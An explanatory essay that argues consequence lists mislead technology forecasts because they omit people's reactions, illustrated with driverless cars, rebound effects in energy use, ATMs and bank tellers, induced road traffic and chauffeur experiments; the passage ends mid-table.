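# Why lists of first-order consequences mislead forecasts of a technology's impact, and what does better

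## What is a first-order consequence list, and what does it leave out?

Technology forecasting tries to predict how an invention will affect people, firms and governments, and much of it is written as lists. For example, Geoff Nesnow published a list of the implications of driverless cars and trucks in 2016, and his 2018 revision had 73 entries. *Mind-blowing implications*, a column in Canadian Auto Dealer, picked out more than a dozen of them. In these entries, Nesnow predicts that people will stop owning cars and that driver's licences will slowly disappear, along with most state motor vehicle departments. Car insurance in its present form will go, as will local mechanics, dealers, car washes and petrol stations. Roads will wear out more slowly because vehicles will be lighter and cover fewer miles. He also expects bars to sell more alcohol.

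A reader can rebuild most of these entries in three steps. The first is to assume that the car drives itself and everyone can get one. The second is to remove what it replaces, which is the human driver and, somewhat later, the privately owned car. The third is to hold the rest of the world fixed and see what no longer has a purpose. Without drivers there is nobody to license, without private owners a dealer has no customers, and without crashes there is little to insure. The steps need no data, and a writer can repeat them for as long as he can think of things connected to cars. Even when Nesnow expects resistance, he assumes the outcome, writing that lobbyists for the car and oil industries will try "unsuccessfully" to stop the driverless car.

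Futurist Speaker's *28 Reasons why driverless tech will be the most disruptive technology* has the same structure. Its introduction says that as transport gets faster, cheaper and easier, "we will simply do more of it", but most of the numbered items are written as if travel won't increase. According to the list, one driverless car will replace roughly 30 ordinary ones, and a fleet of 30,000 will take over half the peak commuter traffic in a city of two million. Those figures make sense only if the number of trips stays roughly the same.

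### Effects and reactions

Both documents are *consequence lists*, forecasts made up of separate implications that the writer derives from the technology alone. A typical entry is a *first-order consequence*, the direct effect of a technology if everyone otherwise behaves as before. For example, when a supermarket opens a second till, the queue halves if the same shoppers come at the same times. But people who used to avoid the shop at six o'clock may notice the short queue and start coming then, so the queue grows again. This is a *reaction*, a change in behaviour, prices or rules that the direct effect provokes and that alters the effect itself. *Equilibrium reasoning* forecasts only the end of this process, the state in which no one has reason to change their behaviour further, given what everyone else does. For a row of open tills, it predicts queues of about equal length, since anyone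 in a longer one would move.

Economists express the strength of a reaction as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one per cent change in another. If a café raises its prices by 10 per cent and sells 5 per cent fewer cups, the elasticity is about −0.5. *Induced demand* is extra use of a service that appears because the service became cheaper, faster or easier. For example, a household that gets free grocery delivery may order three times a week instead of once. The *rebound effect* is the share of an expected saving that is lost because higher efficiency leads to more use. If a family fits bulbs that should save 100 kilowatt-hours a year, but leaves the lights on longer and saves only 80, the rebound is 20 per cent.

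Organisations react too, usually more slowly than shoppers. *Institutional adaptation* means the changes in organisations, laws, professions and norms that follow a technology, as when exam boards rewrote their mathematics papers because pupils now owned calculators. *Transformative AI* is AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. An example would be a system that changed what most people do all day, as the tractor and the factory did for farming families.

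### Two meanings of "second-order"

People who find such lists shallow tend to ask for second-order consequences, a phrase with two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean the next link in a causal chain, as when driverless cars end drink-driving and bars therefore sell more alcohol. It can also mean a reaction, in which the first effect makes people do something that changes that effect. Nesnow's alcohol entry is only a further link in the chain, because extra bar sales don't bring drink-driving back.

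Much of *Cars and second order consequences* (2017), by the technology analyst Benedict Evans, traces chains of consequences. Evans says he is describing where change might come and why, and that he can't say what will happen. Electric cars need no petrol, so the roughly 150,000 petrol stations in the United States will probably close. These stations make very little money from petrol and depend on their shops, where people buy snacks, fizzy drinks and cigarettes on impulse. Well over half of American tobacco sales happen at petrol stations. Some of that trade would move to other shops, but Evans cites evidence that smokers buy less when cigarettes are not in front of them. He notes that car crashes kill 35,000 Americans a year and tobacco kills 500,000, so a 7 per cent fall in tobacco deaths would save as many lives as ending fatal crashes. An effect several steps removed from the electric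 car could therefore be large, but it doesn't change the first step, because electric cars still sell whether smokers quit or buy their cigarettes elsewhere.

On congestion, the essay goes beyond first-order consequences. Driverless cars can travel closer together than cars driven by people, need no traffic lights and don't cause the waves of braking that produce jams without any obstruction. Accidents, which by some estimates cause up to a third of congestion, would mostly stop. All this raises road capacity, but Evans points out that extra capacity brings extra traffic, as people take new trips or give up public transport, and that congestion "might rise back to where you started". Similarly, a car that drops its passenger at the door no longer circles the block looking for a parking space, but it has to make a new trip to collect them. He adds that cheap robotaxis could take enough passengers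 from buses to close marginal routes, which would push more people into taxis and put more vehicles on the road.

These are real reactions, but Evans found them because he already knew that new road space fills up, as transport researchers had long known. Asking "and then what?" once more would not have told him that. Towards the end of the essay he returns to the first-order answer, asking where people will choose to live if "there are no traffic jams on your commute". He also stops just short of describing a feedback loop when he discusses fuel duty. The duty raises 4 per cent of British tax revenue, and Evans observes that governments will have to replace it with some other tax. If they choose a charge on electric driving, it will affect how many people buy electric cars and how far they drive them. A longer chain of consequences therefore gives a forecaster more chances of coming across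 a reaction, but no way of recognising one.

### From the space programme to the futures wheel

People wanted to look past the direct effects of technology long before driverless cars. In 1962 NASA gave the American Academy of Arts and Sciences a grant to study how space exploration would affect American life. The project sought ways to anticipate, detect and measure secondary effects, and it produced three books, according to the Academy's *Space Exploration and Society*. One compared the space programme with the railways. Another proposed social indicators, which are statistics on how well a society is doing rather than how much it produces. The last was *Second-Order Consequences* (1969), by Raymond Bauer with Richard Rosenbloom and Laure Sharp, subtitled *A Methodological Essay on the Impact of Technology*.

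That same year Congress received the National Academy of Sciences' *Technology* (1969), a report that Representative Emilio Daddario had requested on a new activity called technology assessment. *Technology Assessment*, published by the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), quotes Joseph Coates's later definition of the activity as the study of how introducing, extending or modifying a technology affects society, with emphasis on consequences that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". The Academy's panel had planned to study past failures of foresight to learn how to do better. It gave up because technologies and their problems varied too much for any reasonable number of cases to represent them. How accurate such assessments had been remained an open question.

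In *Technology Assessment*, the economist Guy Black (1971) proposed that an assessment office act as a "wide open receptor", taking suggested effects from anyone, filing duplicates together and discarding spurious ones with as little effort as possible. He expected the number of distinct ideas to level off after a while. The office would model and seriously analyse only the ideas that survived, so the list was raw material for a forecast. Black also used "first-order" in another sense, to mean the goal a programme seeks, and "second-order" to mean its unwanted and unexpected by-products. These definitions sort effects by intention and leave out feedback. They also blur the difference between unintended and unexpected effects. Andrews (2024), in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller and warns the patient not to drive. The doctor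 doesn't intend the drowsiness but fully expects it.

The futures wheel turns the list into a diagram. Jerome Glenn invented it in 1971, as a student, and it is still a common tool in workshops. Glenn (2021) describes the procedure in *The Futures Wheel*. A group writes a trend or event in the middle of a sheet of paper and draws spokes to its primary impacts. The leader then asks everyone to "forget about the original item" and name the likely impacts of each primary impact, which form a second ring, and so on outwards. This instruction keeps the group moving, but it also draws attention away from the original item, which is what a reaction would change. Glenn does say that higher-order consequences "occasionally cycle back", as when more highways produce more drivers, who produce congestion, which produces more highways. But the group finds such a loop only if someone happens to notice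 it.

### What lists are good for

The obvious merit of a futures wheel is breadth. Bengston (2015), in *The Futures Wheel*, describes a US Forest Service exercise on the prospect that northern forests will grow uniformly old. It began with five first-order implications, those that follow with no other event in between, which branched into 26 second-order and 122 third-order ones. A forester working alone might not have listed some of the third-order implications, such as a loss of wildlife tourism as habitats change, or stronger protection for tribes' spiritual ties to big trees. Bengston attributes this partly to who takes part, and recommends a mix of specialists and outsiders. Glenn had worried that economists would mostly think of economic effects, so his second version of the wheel makes the group go through a set of domains, such as political, cultural and environmental.

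Lists also reach people with a stake in the outcome, which is useful even if an entry turns out to be wrong. Nesnow's list reached a magazine for car dealers because one entry predicted that car dealers would disappear, and the editor told his readers it was worth their time. Lists can also start arguments with little effort. Glenn recalls a wheel for the National Security Agency on the rising cost of software, on which one branch led to "more control" and another to "less control". He thinks the contradiction was useful because it showed that managers could respond to the same event in opposite ways.

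A list of consequences is not a forecast, and Glenn and Bengston, both experts on the method, warn against reading its entries as what will happen. If each of the three steps from the centre to the third ring has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, an entry in the third ring has only about a 34 per cent chance of happening, but it looks the same on the page as the more likely entries nearer the centre.

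### Four omissions

The most serious omission from these lists is how people will react to the technology. A forecast that leaves out their reactions in effect assumes there will be none. Nesnow's prediction that roads will wear more slowly depends on vehicles travelling fewer miles, and HERE's *Everything you'll love about a driverless future*, a mapping company's digest of his essay, also predicts fewer vehicles and smaller roads. Both assume that demand for travel will stay the same as travel becomes cheap and effortless. Traffic models and experiments can test whether total mileage would in fact fall. Andrews counts other people's responses among the uncertainties that no amount of data removes. That is true of the details, but the direction of the response is often known well enough, as it was to Evans in the case of road space.

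Entries also interact. If the bars on Nesnow's list sell more partly because people go out more often, those people need a ride there and back, so the vehicle miles on his list go up too. Futurist Speaker expects more than five million acres of parking to become available and sell as prime real estate, but putting so much land on the market at once would lower its price. The same list predicts that upwards of 80 per cent of driverless fleets will be built for a single passenger, which makes it hard for a small fleet to carry half the rush-hour passengers. The National Academies' *Structuring the Tasks of Assessment and Response*, an appendix to the 1969 report of the panel on technology assessment, observes that work which starts from one technology and moves outward can miss effects that several technologies and policies produce together, such as the decay of American city centres. One remedy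 it considers is to start with an area such as housing or employment and ask how all the relevant technologies will affect it.

Most entries leave out timing, which can change what they mean. "The number of taxi and truck drivers will drop, eventually to zero" implies mass redundancy if the drop is fast, but Evans concluded that over 20 or 30 years firms could stop replacing drivers without putting many out of work directly. The average long-haul driver in America was 49, about 90,000 of some 1.5 million were leaving each year, and over half would be gone within ten years whatever happened to the technology. Partial automation might slow these departures, since he also thinks that being able to rest in the back would make the job more attractive. Lists also tend to assume that change will come too quickly. Andrews reports a common finding from research on everyday habits, that people take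 up a new technology more slowly than they would if it simply replaced the old one, because they have to learn new routines and get used to how it changes the way they are seen. A driver who switches to an electric car has to plan around its range, and may miss the noise.

A first-order list also leaves out magnitude. Black remarked that highway engineers routinely forecast the traffic on a road they are about to widen, and that their errors are notorious, but a list gives no numerical forecast at all. Evans estimates that removing the driver would cut the cost of an on-demand ride by perhaps three quarters. If the elasticity of demand stays constant as the price falls, the number of rides is multiplied by 0.25 raised to the power of that elasticity. For illustration, an elasticity of −0.2 gives about a third more rides, −0.5 gives twice as many, and −1 gives four times as many. The entry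 "people will take more rides" is true in all three cases, so a city engineer could not use it to decide how much kerb to set aside for pick-ups.

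## How do people's reactions change the size or direction of an effect?

Suppose a carmaker doubles the distance its cars can travel on a litre of petrol. A list of first-order consequences would include a halving of petrol use, which is right only if people drive as far as before. But driving is now cheaper, so they will probably drive more. How much more depends on the elasticity of demand for driving, which we can use to forecast petrol use with a short calculation.

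### From elasticity to rebound

Let efficiency, here kilometres per litre, rise by a factor *e*. If the price of petrol stays the same and petrol is the only cost of driving, the cost of a kilometre falls to 1/*e* of its old level. Write η for the elasticity of demand with its minus sign dropped, and assume that it is the same at every price. The distance people drive then grows by a factor of *e*^η. Each kilometre takes only 1/*e* as much petrol as before, so total petrol use changes by a factor of *e*^η ÷ *e*, which is *e*^(η−1). For a doubling of efficiency, *e* is 2:

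| Elasticity (η) | Distance driven | Petrol used | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the list's assumption) | no change | −50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% | 41% |
| 1 | +100% | no change | 100% |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% | 183% |

The last column compares the actual saving with the 50 per cent expected from the list. At an elasticity of 0.5, petrol use falls by 29.3 per cent, so drivers' reactions cancel 20.7 of the 50 points, or 41 per cent of the expected saving. At 1, they cancel all of it. At 1.5, the more efficient cars burn more petrol in total than the old ones did, a rebound above 100 per cent known as *backfire*. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the elasticity is above or below 1 therefore doesn't know whether petrol use will rise or fall.

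For small improvements, the rebound almost equals the size of the elasticity, so economists often use the elasticity to estimate the rebound. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, note that with an elasticity of −0.5, consumers take back 50 per cent of a marginal saving. The table shows 41 per cent because a doubling is much larger than a marginal improvement.

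The result depends heavily on the assumption that petrol is the only cost of driving. Drivers also pay for the car and insurance, and their time has a value. If petrol makes up a quarter of the cost of a kilometre, doubling efficiency cuts that cost by only 12.5 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, people then drive 22 per cent more and petrol use falls by 39 per cent, whereas it would rise by 41 per cent if petrol were the only cost. With a quarter share, a small improvement in efficiency increases petrol use only if the elasticity is above 4.

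### Cash machines and bank tellers

The same calculation works for jobs, because the number of workers a trade needs is its output divided by output per worker. The economist James Bessen writes in a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, that machines took over 98 per cent of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of weaving jobs grew. Each weaver ended up making 50 times as much cloth, so total output must have grown more than fiftyfold. Bessen attributes the growth to highly elastic demand as cloth became cheaper, though populations and incomes were also rising.

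Bessen's modern example is the cash machine. In a June 2011 interview, President Obama used it to illustrate how technology displaces labour. The economist Timothy Taylor quotes the interview in *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (Conversable Economist, 2015) and admits that he too would have guessed that teller numbers fell as the machines spread. This is a first-order inference that the bank needs fewer people to hand out cash because the machine does it.

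In an article for the IMF (2015), Bessen reports that the average urban bank branch employed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. With the same number of branches, 35 per cent of those jobs would have gone. But branches had become cheaper to run and banks were competing for market share, so the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Multiplying 0.65 by 1.43 gives 0.93, so about 7 per cent of the urban jobs disappeared, and the new branches made up for four-fifths of the expected loss. Nationally, Bessen found no decrease in teller jobs, and an article in Fortune (2026) describes American teller employment as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010.

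These figures give an elasticity of about 0.8, but that estimate could be wrong in either direction. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, quotes the economist David Autor, who points out that deregulation also allowed banks to open more branches. Giving the machines all the credit therefore makes the reaction look too strong. But tellers' wages are only part of what a branch costs, so that cost fell by less than 35 per cent, and a given number of new branches implies a stronger response to it. Bessen's averages are not enough to tell which error is larger. Autor also describes a reaction that the formula leaves out. Once tellers spent less time counting cash, banks had them sell credit cards, loans and investments, which made them worth keeping.

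Teller numbers did eventually fall, from 397,607 in 2014 to 248,195 in 2024, a drop of 38 per cent (Data USA, *Tellers*). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* projects a further 13 per cent fall in jobs between 2025 and 2035. It attributes the earlier growth to the spread of branches, which are now closing as customers use their phones for tasks such as depositing cheques.

Oks argues that the smartphone reduced bank teller employment, which the cash machine had not done. Cash machines had reached saturation long before the decline began, and teller employment was about the same in 2010 as before the financial crisis. The number of bank branches per head peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30 per cent, mostly in wealthier areas, where customers were more likely to take up digital banking first. This is good evidence for his explanation, although the steepest losses came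 during the pandemic, which kept people out of branches for other reasons.

The cash machine lowered the cost of a branch, and banks responded by opening more. Mobile banking then reduced the number of branches that customers wanted at any given cost. A forecaster in 2010 who knew the elasticity exactly would still have missed the fall, because the elasticity describes a demand that was about to disappear. Vice President J. D. Vance made this mistake by assuming that the result of the banks' reaction, which Obama had left out, was permanent. When an interviewer asked him about AI and obsolescence, he replied that there are more tellers today than when the cash machine was created, which, as Oks points out, has not been true for years.

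### Feedback

So far people have reacted once, to a lower price. Often their reaction changes the conditions they were reacting to, and they react again. If each round feeds back a share *g* of the change before it, a direct effect *D* grows to *D* + *gD* + *g*²*D* and so on. As long as *g* lies between −1 and 1, this series adds up to

total effect = direct effect ÷ (1 − *g*).

When *g* is positive, feedback amplifies the effect. *General equilibrium thinking*, a forum post about how to choose between charitable causes, gives the example of a person who becomes vegan. Their purchases help fund vegan food companies, which can then sell more. If every ten new vegans led to five more in this way, *g* would be 0.5 and the total effect would be twice the direct one. At a *g* of 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until something outside the formula stops it, such as a lack of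 people left to convert.

When *g* is negative, feedback dampens the effect. The same post describes crowding out, in which a government cuts its own spending on a health programme because donors are paying for it. If the government cuts its spending by 50 cents for each dollar the budget grows, and restores it at the same rate when the budget shrinks, *g* is −0.5 and a $1 million gift adds about $667,000 to the budget. The traffic that fills new road space, as Evans described, reduces the relief from congestion in the same way. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Rebound Effects* calls the result a "self-limiting equilibrium".

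The post recommends that estimates of a donation's benefit state the direct effect, the likely reaction and the size of that reaction separately, so that readers can dispute one without rejecting the others. One commenter objected to the post's title because economists use "general equilibrium" more narrowly, to mean an analysis of many markets that adjust together.

The formula can be applied to the oil market. Suppose more efficient cars would cut oil use by 1 per cent at the old price. If the elasticity of supply is 1, the price has to fall by 1 per cent before producers reduce output to match. If the elasticity of demand is 0.4, the lower price brings back 0.4 per cent of demand. So *g* is −0.4, the final saving is 1 ÷ 1.4, or 71 per cent, of the direct one, and the rebound is 29 per cent. Gillingham and colleagues report about 30 per cent for the same elasticities, from work by the economist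 Severin Borenstein. In their less favourable case, with a supply elasticity of 0.2 and a demand elasticity of 0.6, the rebound could reach 76 per cent. There *g* is −3, and the formula gives 75 per cent. Rounds of adjustment that large would overshoot instead of settling down, but the formula still gives the point at which supply equals demand.

A negative *g* always makes the divisor larger than 1, so this kind of feedback can shrink an effect almost to nothing but can't reverse it. Gillingham and colleagues similarly argue that a fall in the price of oil can never produce backfire by itself. Anyone who predicts that efficiency will increase energy use therefore needs another mechanism, and the usual candidate is economic growth.

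### How large is the energy rebound?

The English economist William Stanley Jevons proposed that mechanism in *The Coal Question* (1865). Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2013) trace the idea of backfire to this book in *The rebound effect is overplayed*. Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would not save Britain's coal, because they would make steam power cheaper, more industries would adopt it, and the resulting growth would use more coal than the engines saved. Britain did go on to burn more coal, but this doesn't settle whether he was right, because a growing economy burns more coal anyway. Settling it would require comparing a world with the better engine to one without it. Gillingham and his co-authors make the same point about modern energy use.

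For households, economists can get closer to such a test. In their 2015 review, Gillingham and colleagues selected studies with credible methods and found elasticities of roughly 0.05 to 0.40 for driving and electricity in rich countries, with most of the implied rebounds between 5 and 25 per cent. With rebounds of that size, doubling efficiency would cut energy use by 41 to 48 per cent. A forecast of 50 per cent, based only on first-order consequences, would be only slightly wrong, so people's reactions do not always make such forecasts inaccurate enough to mislead.

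Two field studies in the review are harder to interpret. When researchers gave households more efficient washing machines, the elasticity of clothes washing was only 0.06. In Mexico, a programme that helped people replace old appliances cut electricity use by just 7 per cent for refrigerators and increased it for air conditioners. The increase may not be backfire, because households also received cash payments and the new appliances may have been larger or quieter. The review therefore distinguishes a "zero-cost breakthrough", in which only efficiency changes, from an improvement brought about by a policy, which may also change the product's price and quality. If the policy is expensive enough, people have less to spend on everything else and the rebound can be negative.

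Household studies miss what happens in the rest of the economy. Someone who saves on petrol may spend the money on a flight, and firms may switch to methods that need more energy. Gillingham and colleagues put the consumer rebound at 20 to 40 per cent once they include the other things people buy. They add 20 to 30 per cent for falling oil prices and a small amount for growth. They doubt that the total exceeds 60 per cent in most cases, but they call this figure a subjective assessment, and about half of it comes from effects that researchers have modelled more often than measured.

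*Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies of whole economies and reaches a higher estimate. In 21 of the studies, researchers used computable general equilibrium models, which are sets of equations for how producers, consumers and markets adjust to one another. They ran each model with and without an improvement in efficiency and compared the energy use. Rebound averaged 58 per cent in these studies, with a median of 55. It averaged 71 per cent in the other 12, which used methods such as statistical analysis of historical data. The review concludes that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings, and that many official energy scenarios are therefore too optimistic.

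The results behind these averages vary very widely. When the modellers varied their assumptions, results ranged from about 12 per cent to more than 200. One of the statistical studies gives country estimates from −2,716 per cent for Brazil to +636 per cent for Indonesia, which Brockway and colleagues call rather implausible. They put particular weight on a model of the world economy that gave about 50 per cent, and also single out a statistical study of the United States that gave about 100 per cent after four years.

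Much of the spread comes from the economies and assumptions that researchers choose. The same 5 per cent improvement in industrial efficiency produced a rebound of more than 100 per cent in a model of Scotland and about 30 per cent in a model of the United Kingdom. Scotland exports a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so cheaper production increased its exports, while the United Kingdom sells little electricity abroad. In the UK model, the rebound for electricity rose from 21 to 47 per cent when the modellers let the supply of labour expand. The most influential assumption is how easily firms can substitute energy for labour and machines. The more easily they can, the more their energy use rises when energy becomes cheaper. Most of the models also assume that improving efficiency costs nothing.

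Gillingham and colleagues had raised this objection six years earlier. They argued that the right structural assumptions can produce almost any result, and that the models rely on historical correlations that may not be causal. They expected energy and other inputs to be complements, which would keep the growth effect small. Brockway and colleagues concede that the link between measured substitution and the values in the models is "tenuous", but they think it matters that such different methods mostly give large rebounds. The American study that found a 100 per cent rebound uses data up to 2016, so Gillingham and colleagues could not have considered it.

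The two reviews agree more than their conclusions suggest, since 58 per cent is just below the 60 per cent that Gillingham and colleagues think is unlikely to be exceeded. A forecaster could reasonably assume that consumers' direct responses cancel 10 or 20 per cent of a saving and that responses across the economy cancel around half, with a wide margin of error on the second figure. Neither review establishes that backfire is the general rule. It is most plausible in industries like Scottish power, where energy is a large part of the cost and buyers elsewhere will buy any extra output.

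### When an elasticity stops being constant

Demand for most things levels off. People in a cold house will use better insulation partly to keep warmer, but once the house is comfortable, any further improvement reduces their energy use. Suppose that efficiency doubles three times while the elasticity falls from 1.5 to 1 and then to 0.5. The first doubling raises energy use by 41 per cent, the second leaves it unchanged and the third cuts it by 29 per cent, returning it to its original level. A forecaster who assumed that the elasticity would stay at 1.5 would predict that energy use nearly triples.

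Real elasticities vary this much. One study in the 2015 review put the short-run elasticity of American petrol demand at 0.21 to 0.34 in the late 1970s and at 0.03 to 0.08 in the early 2000s. Elasticities also differ between places. Another study found 0.46 for driving in Germany, where public transport is better, while a study of Canada found 0.08. They also depend on how long people have to adjust. When petrol prices change, people can drop a trip at once, but they need years to replace a car or move closer to work, and economists have few credible estimates of these slower responses.

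People react to changes in safety as well as price. Drivers who feel safer tend to drive faster and closer together, and the Victoria Transport Policy Institute reports that in most research this offsets about a third of the potential gain from safety features. Early studies predicted that high-mounted brake lights would prevent 35 per cent of rear-end collisions, but they prevented 4.3 per cent once every new car had to have them. The institute treats the shortfall as a reaction by drivers, though part of it may be because drivers stop noticing a new kind of light when every car has one.

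In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas gave a more general reason for distrusting past relationships. His argument, known as the *Lucas critique*, is that a relationship estimated under one set of rules may not hold when the rules change, because people's behaviour depends on what they expect, and new rules change their expectations. Lucas was writing about economic policy, where higher inflation had for years tended to go with lower unemployment. If a government relied on that pattern and let prices rise to create jobs, the extra jobs would disappear once workers and firms expected the inflation and built it into wages and prices.

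Forecasts of a petrol tax's effect may be too low if they are based on how drivers react to ordinary price changes. One study cited by Gillingham and colleagues found that drivers respond more strongly to petrol taxes than to other price changes, perhaps because they expect a tax to last. The evidence on fuel economy is mixed. One study found that drivers respond less to better fuel economy than to cheaper petrol, another found no difference, and a third found that they respond more. A forecast based on how banks responded to lower costs while the law restricted new branches would likewise have underestimated how many branches they would open after deregulation.

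Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and the constraints they face, since wants should change less than behaviour when the rules change. But these models need assumptions about wants, such as how readily people swap one good for another. The wide range of rebound estimates shows how much a model's results can depend on those assumptions.

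## Will driverless cars empty the roads or fill them?

Nesnow made several predictions about traffic that researchers can now test, at least in part. Canadian Auto Dealer summarises them as fewer vehicle miles, an end to private car ownership and far fewer deaths and injuries. He also writes that there will be "few excuses for being late", since people will know when they will arrive, which is possible only if traffic jams become rare. Each of these predictions leaves out how people may react. They may travel more when they don't have to drive, and may send the car on errands without them. More people may buy a car if it can earn money as a taxi while they are at work. And if congestion does fall, the clearer roads will tend to attract more drivers.

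Traffic depends on *vehicle miles travelled*, the total distance driven by all vehicles, with or without passengers. This total can rise while the number of cars falls, since a fleet a tenth the size of today's would produce the same traffic if each car drove ten times as far. The fleet can also shrink only so far. The average American spends 58.6 minutes a day travelling by vehicle, according to a figure cited in *To Own or Not to Own?* (Li and Zardini, 2026). If a private car is in use for about an hour a day, a driverless taxi that carried passengers around the clock could replace about 24 of them. Futurist Speaker's figure of 30 is higher than that, and the achievable number is lower because most people want to travel during the same few hours.

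### Do new roads stay clear?

There are still too few driverless cars to change a city's congestion. But if they raise road capacity as Evans expects, the effect will resemble that of an extra lane, and economists have decades of data on extra lanes.

*The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) compared traffic with the length of interstate highway lanes in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. A plain comparison could mislead, because traffic also affects where governments build. They may add lanes where traffic is growing, or in declining cities they hope to revive. The paper therefore used *instrumental variables*, in this case old maps that predict where the interstates are but should have no other connection with how much people drive today. The maps showed a 1947 plan for the interstate network, the main railways of 1898, and the routes of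 expeditions between 1835 and 1850. Explorers looking for an easy way across the country influenced where roads later went, but they could not have anticipated the demand for driving in a city 150 years later. The method still requires allowing for population and geography, since the 1947 planners set out to connect large cities, which have more traffic anyway.

The preferred estimate was an elasticity of 1.03, meaning that 10 per cent more interstate brought 10.3 per cent more driving on it, so each lane ended up about as busy as before. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.25. The three maps used separately gave 1.10, 1.03 and 0.75, and two simpler methods gave 0.86 and 1.00. These estimates agree more closely than those of energy rebound.

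Duranton and Turner then estimated where the extra traffic came from. Residents driving more accounted for 9 to 39 per cent of it, trucks for 19 to 29 per cent, people moving to the area for 5 to 21 per cent, and drivers switching from other roads for at most 10 per cent. These shares add up to nearly the whole increase only if each is at the top of its range, so the total is better established than its breakdown. Duranton and Turner also found no evidence that providing more buses reduces driving, because when some people leave their cars at home, others use the space. If a driverless fleet took cars off the road by sharing rides, other drivers could fill that space too.

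The planning scholar Robert Cervero had criticised earlier studies of this kind in the magazine ACCESS. He objected that traffic causes road building as well as the reverse. He and Mark Hansen estimated both effects for 34 California counties and found that 10 per cent more road brought 6 per cent more traffic, while 10 per cent more traffic brought 3 per cent more road. He also objected that researchers blamed new roads for traffic that would have come anyway. In a study of 24 freeway expansions, he found that traffic absorbed about 80 per cent of the added capacity within six to eight years. He attributed half of this to outside causes such as growth in jobs and incomes, so traffic caused by the expansions themselves took up about 40 per cent of the added capacity.

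Duranton and Turner's old maps answer the first objection well. If governments had mostly built where traffic was growing, correcting for this would have lowered the estimated elasticity. It rose slightly, which suggests that interstates went to areas with weaker demand. The disagreement over attribution is harder to settle, because Cervero studied corridors over a few years, while Duranton and Turner studied whole metropolitan areas and included people who moved there. The cause matters less to a commuter, since four-fifths of the new space in Cervero's corridors filled up either way.

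The elasticity also differs between cities. Chang, Indra and Maiti (2020), in *Does building highways reduce traffic congestion?*, reanalysed the same data with a method that lets it vary. It fell from 1.45 at the 10th percentile, which represents cities with unusually little traffic for their size and other measured characteristics, to 0.92 at the median and 0.80 at the 90th percentile. They suggest that new roads stimulate less new demand in places that are already badly congested. Their model of greater Los Angeles gave an elasticity of only 0.32. In that model, traffic responds through how much people buy, where they shop and whether they go by car, but not through freight, so 0.32 is probably too low.

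Suppose driverless cars let roads carry 50 per cent more traffic. At an elasticity of 1.03, traffic grows by about 52 per cent and the jams return. At 0.80, traffic grows by 38 per cent and the roads are about 8 per cent less full than before. At 0.32, traffic grows by 14 per cent and the roads are 24 per cent less full. Nesnow could therefore be partly right about punctuality in a city like Los Angeles, but vehicle miles rise in all three cases.

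### What a driverless mile costs

An extra lane makes a journey faster, but a driverless car also makes the travel time less of a burden. Suppose that a mile by car costs $0.60 in money and $0.50 in time, meaning the driver would pay 50 cents to avoid the time at the wheel. If being able to read or sleep halves the cost of time, the total falls from $1.10 to $0.85. With an elasticity of −1, distance is inversely proportional to cost, so people travel 1.10 ÷ 0.85 times as far, or 29 per cent farther. With an elasticity of −0.5, they travel 14 per cent farther.

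Congestion would offset part of this increase. If the extra traffic makes each mile take 20 per cent longer, the cost of time rises to $0.30 a mile and the total to $0.90, which reduces the increase in traffic from 29 to 22 per cent. But that delay costs the passenger of a driverless car only 5 cents a mile, compared with 10 cents for someone driving, so congestion deters less travel than it used to. Roads could therefore become slower than they are now before people decide to stay at home.

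A car driving empty wastes no passenger's time. If a commuter lives 10 miles from the office, sending the car home in the morning and calling it back in the evening adds 20 empty miles, which cost $12 at $0.60 a mile. This saves money whenever a day's parking costs more than $12. The list leaves out these trips because it assumes that self-driving only removes the driver, when it also removes the need for anyone to be in the car.

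### A week with a chauffeur

People can't easily say how much they would use a driverless car, since almost nobody has owned one. According to Jalopnik's *Zombie Miles And Napa Weekends*, survey-based predictions of the increase in vehicle miles ranged from a few per cent to more than 90. Mustapha Harb and his adviser Joan Walker, at the University of California, Berkeley, instead hired chauffeurs to stand in for the driverless car. *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes their pilot, in which 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area had a chauffeur for up to 60 hours in one week. The chauffeurs drove the participants' own cars and could run errands without them. The researchers tracked the participants during that week and in the weeks before and after.

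The participants' cars covered 83 per cent more miles, compared with the 20 or 30 per cent Harb had expected. Every retiree went wine tasting in Napa, a trip they had wanted to make but didn't feel comfortable driving. One commuter, who normally took public transport because parking was expensive, had the chauffeur drop them at work, take the car home and come back in the evening. These trips differ greatly in their value to society, though their miles count equally.

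A larger study followed in Sacramento between August 2019 and March 2020. Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, report that 43 households travelled 60 per cent more vehicle miles when they had a chauffeur. This figure is lower than the pilot's because it covers all the vehicles that household members used. For the chauffeured car alone, the increase was 114 per cent, compared with 82 per cent in the pilot by the researchers' later count. Miles in the households' other cars fell by 53 per cent, and transit trips by about 70 per cent.

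No adult member of the household was in the car for 53.6 per cent of the added miles. Trips with only the chauffeur aboard accounted for 47.5 per cent of the added miles, and driving friends, relatives or children accounted for the rest of the 53.6 per cent. A summary by the US Department of Transportation instead puts the chauffeur-only share at over half. Without the chauffeur-only trips, vehicle miles rose by 33 per cent. That is close to the 29 per cent in the illustration above, which left out empty trips, partly because the illustration used an elasticity of −1.

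The average also hides large differences between households:

| Households | Change in vehicle miles | Change without chauffeur-only trips |
|---|---|---|
| Families with children | +18% | −10% |
| Elderly participants | +121% | +101% |
| Drove over 243 miles a week before | +27% | +5% |
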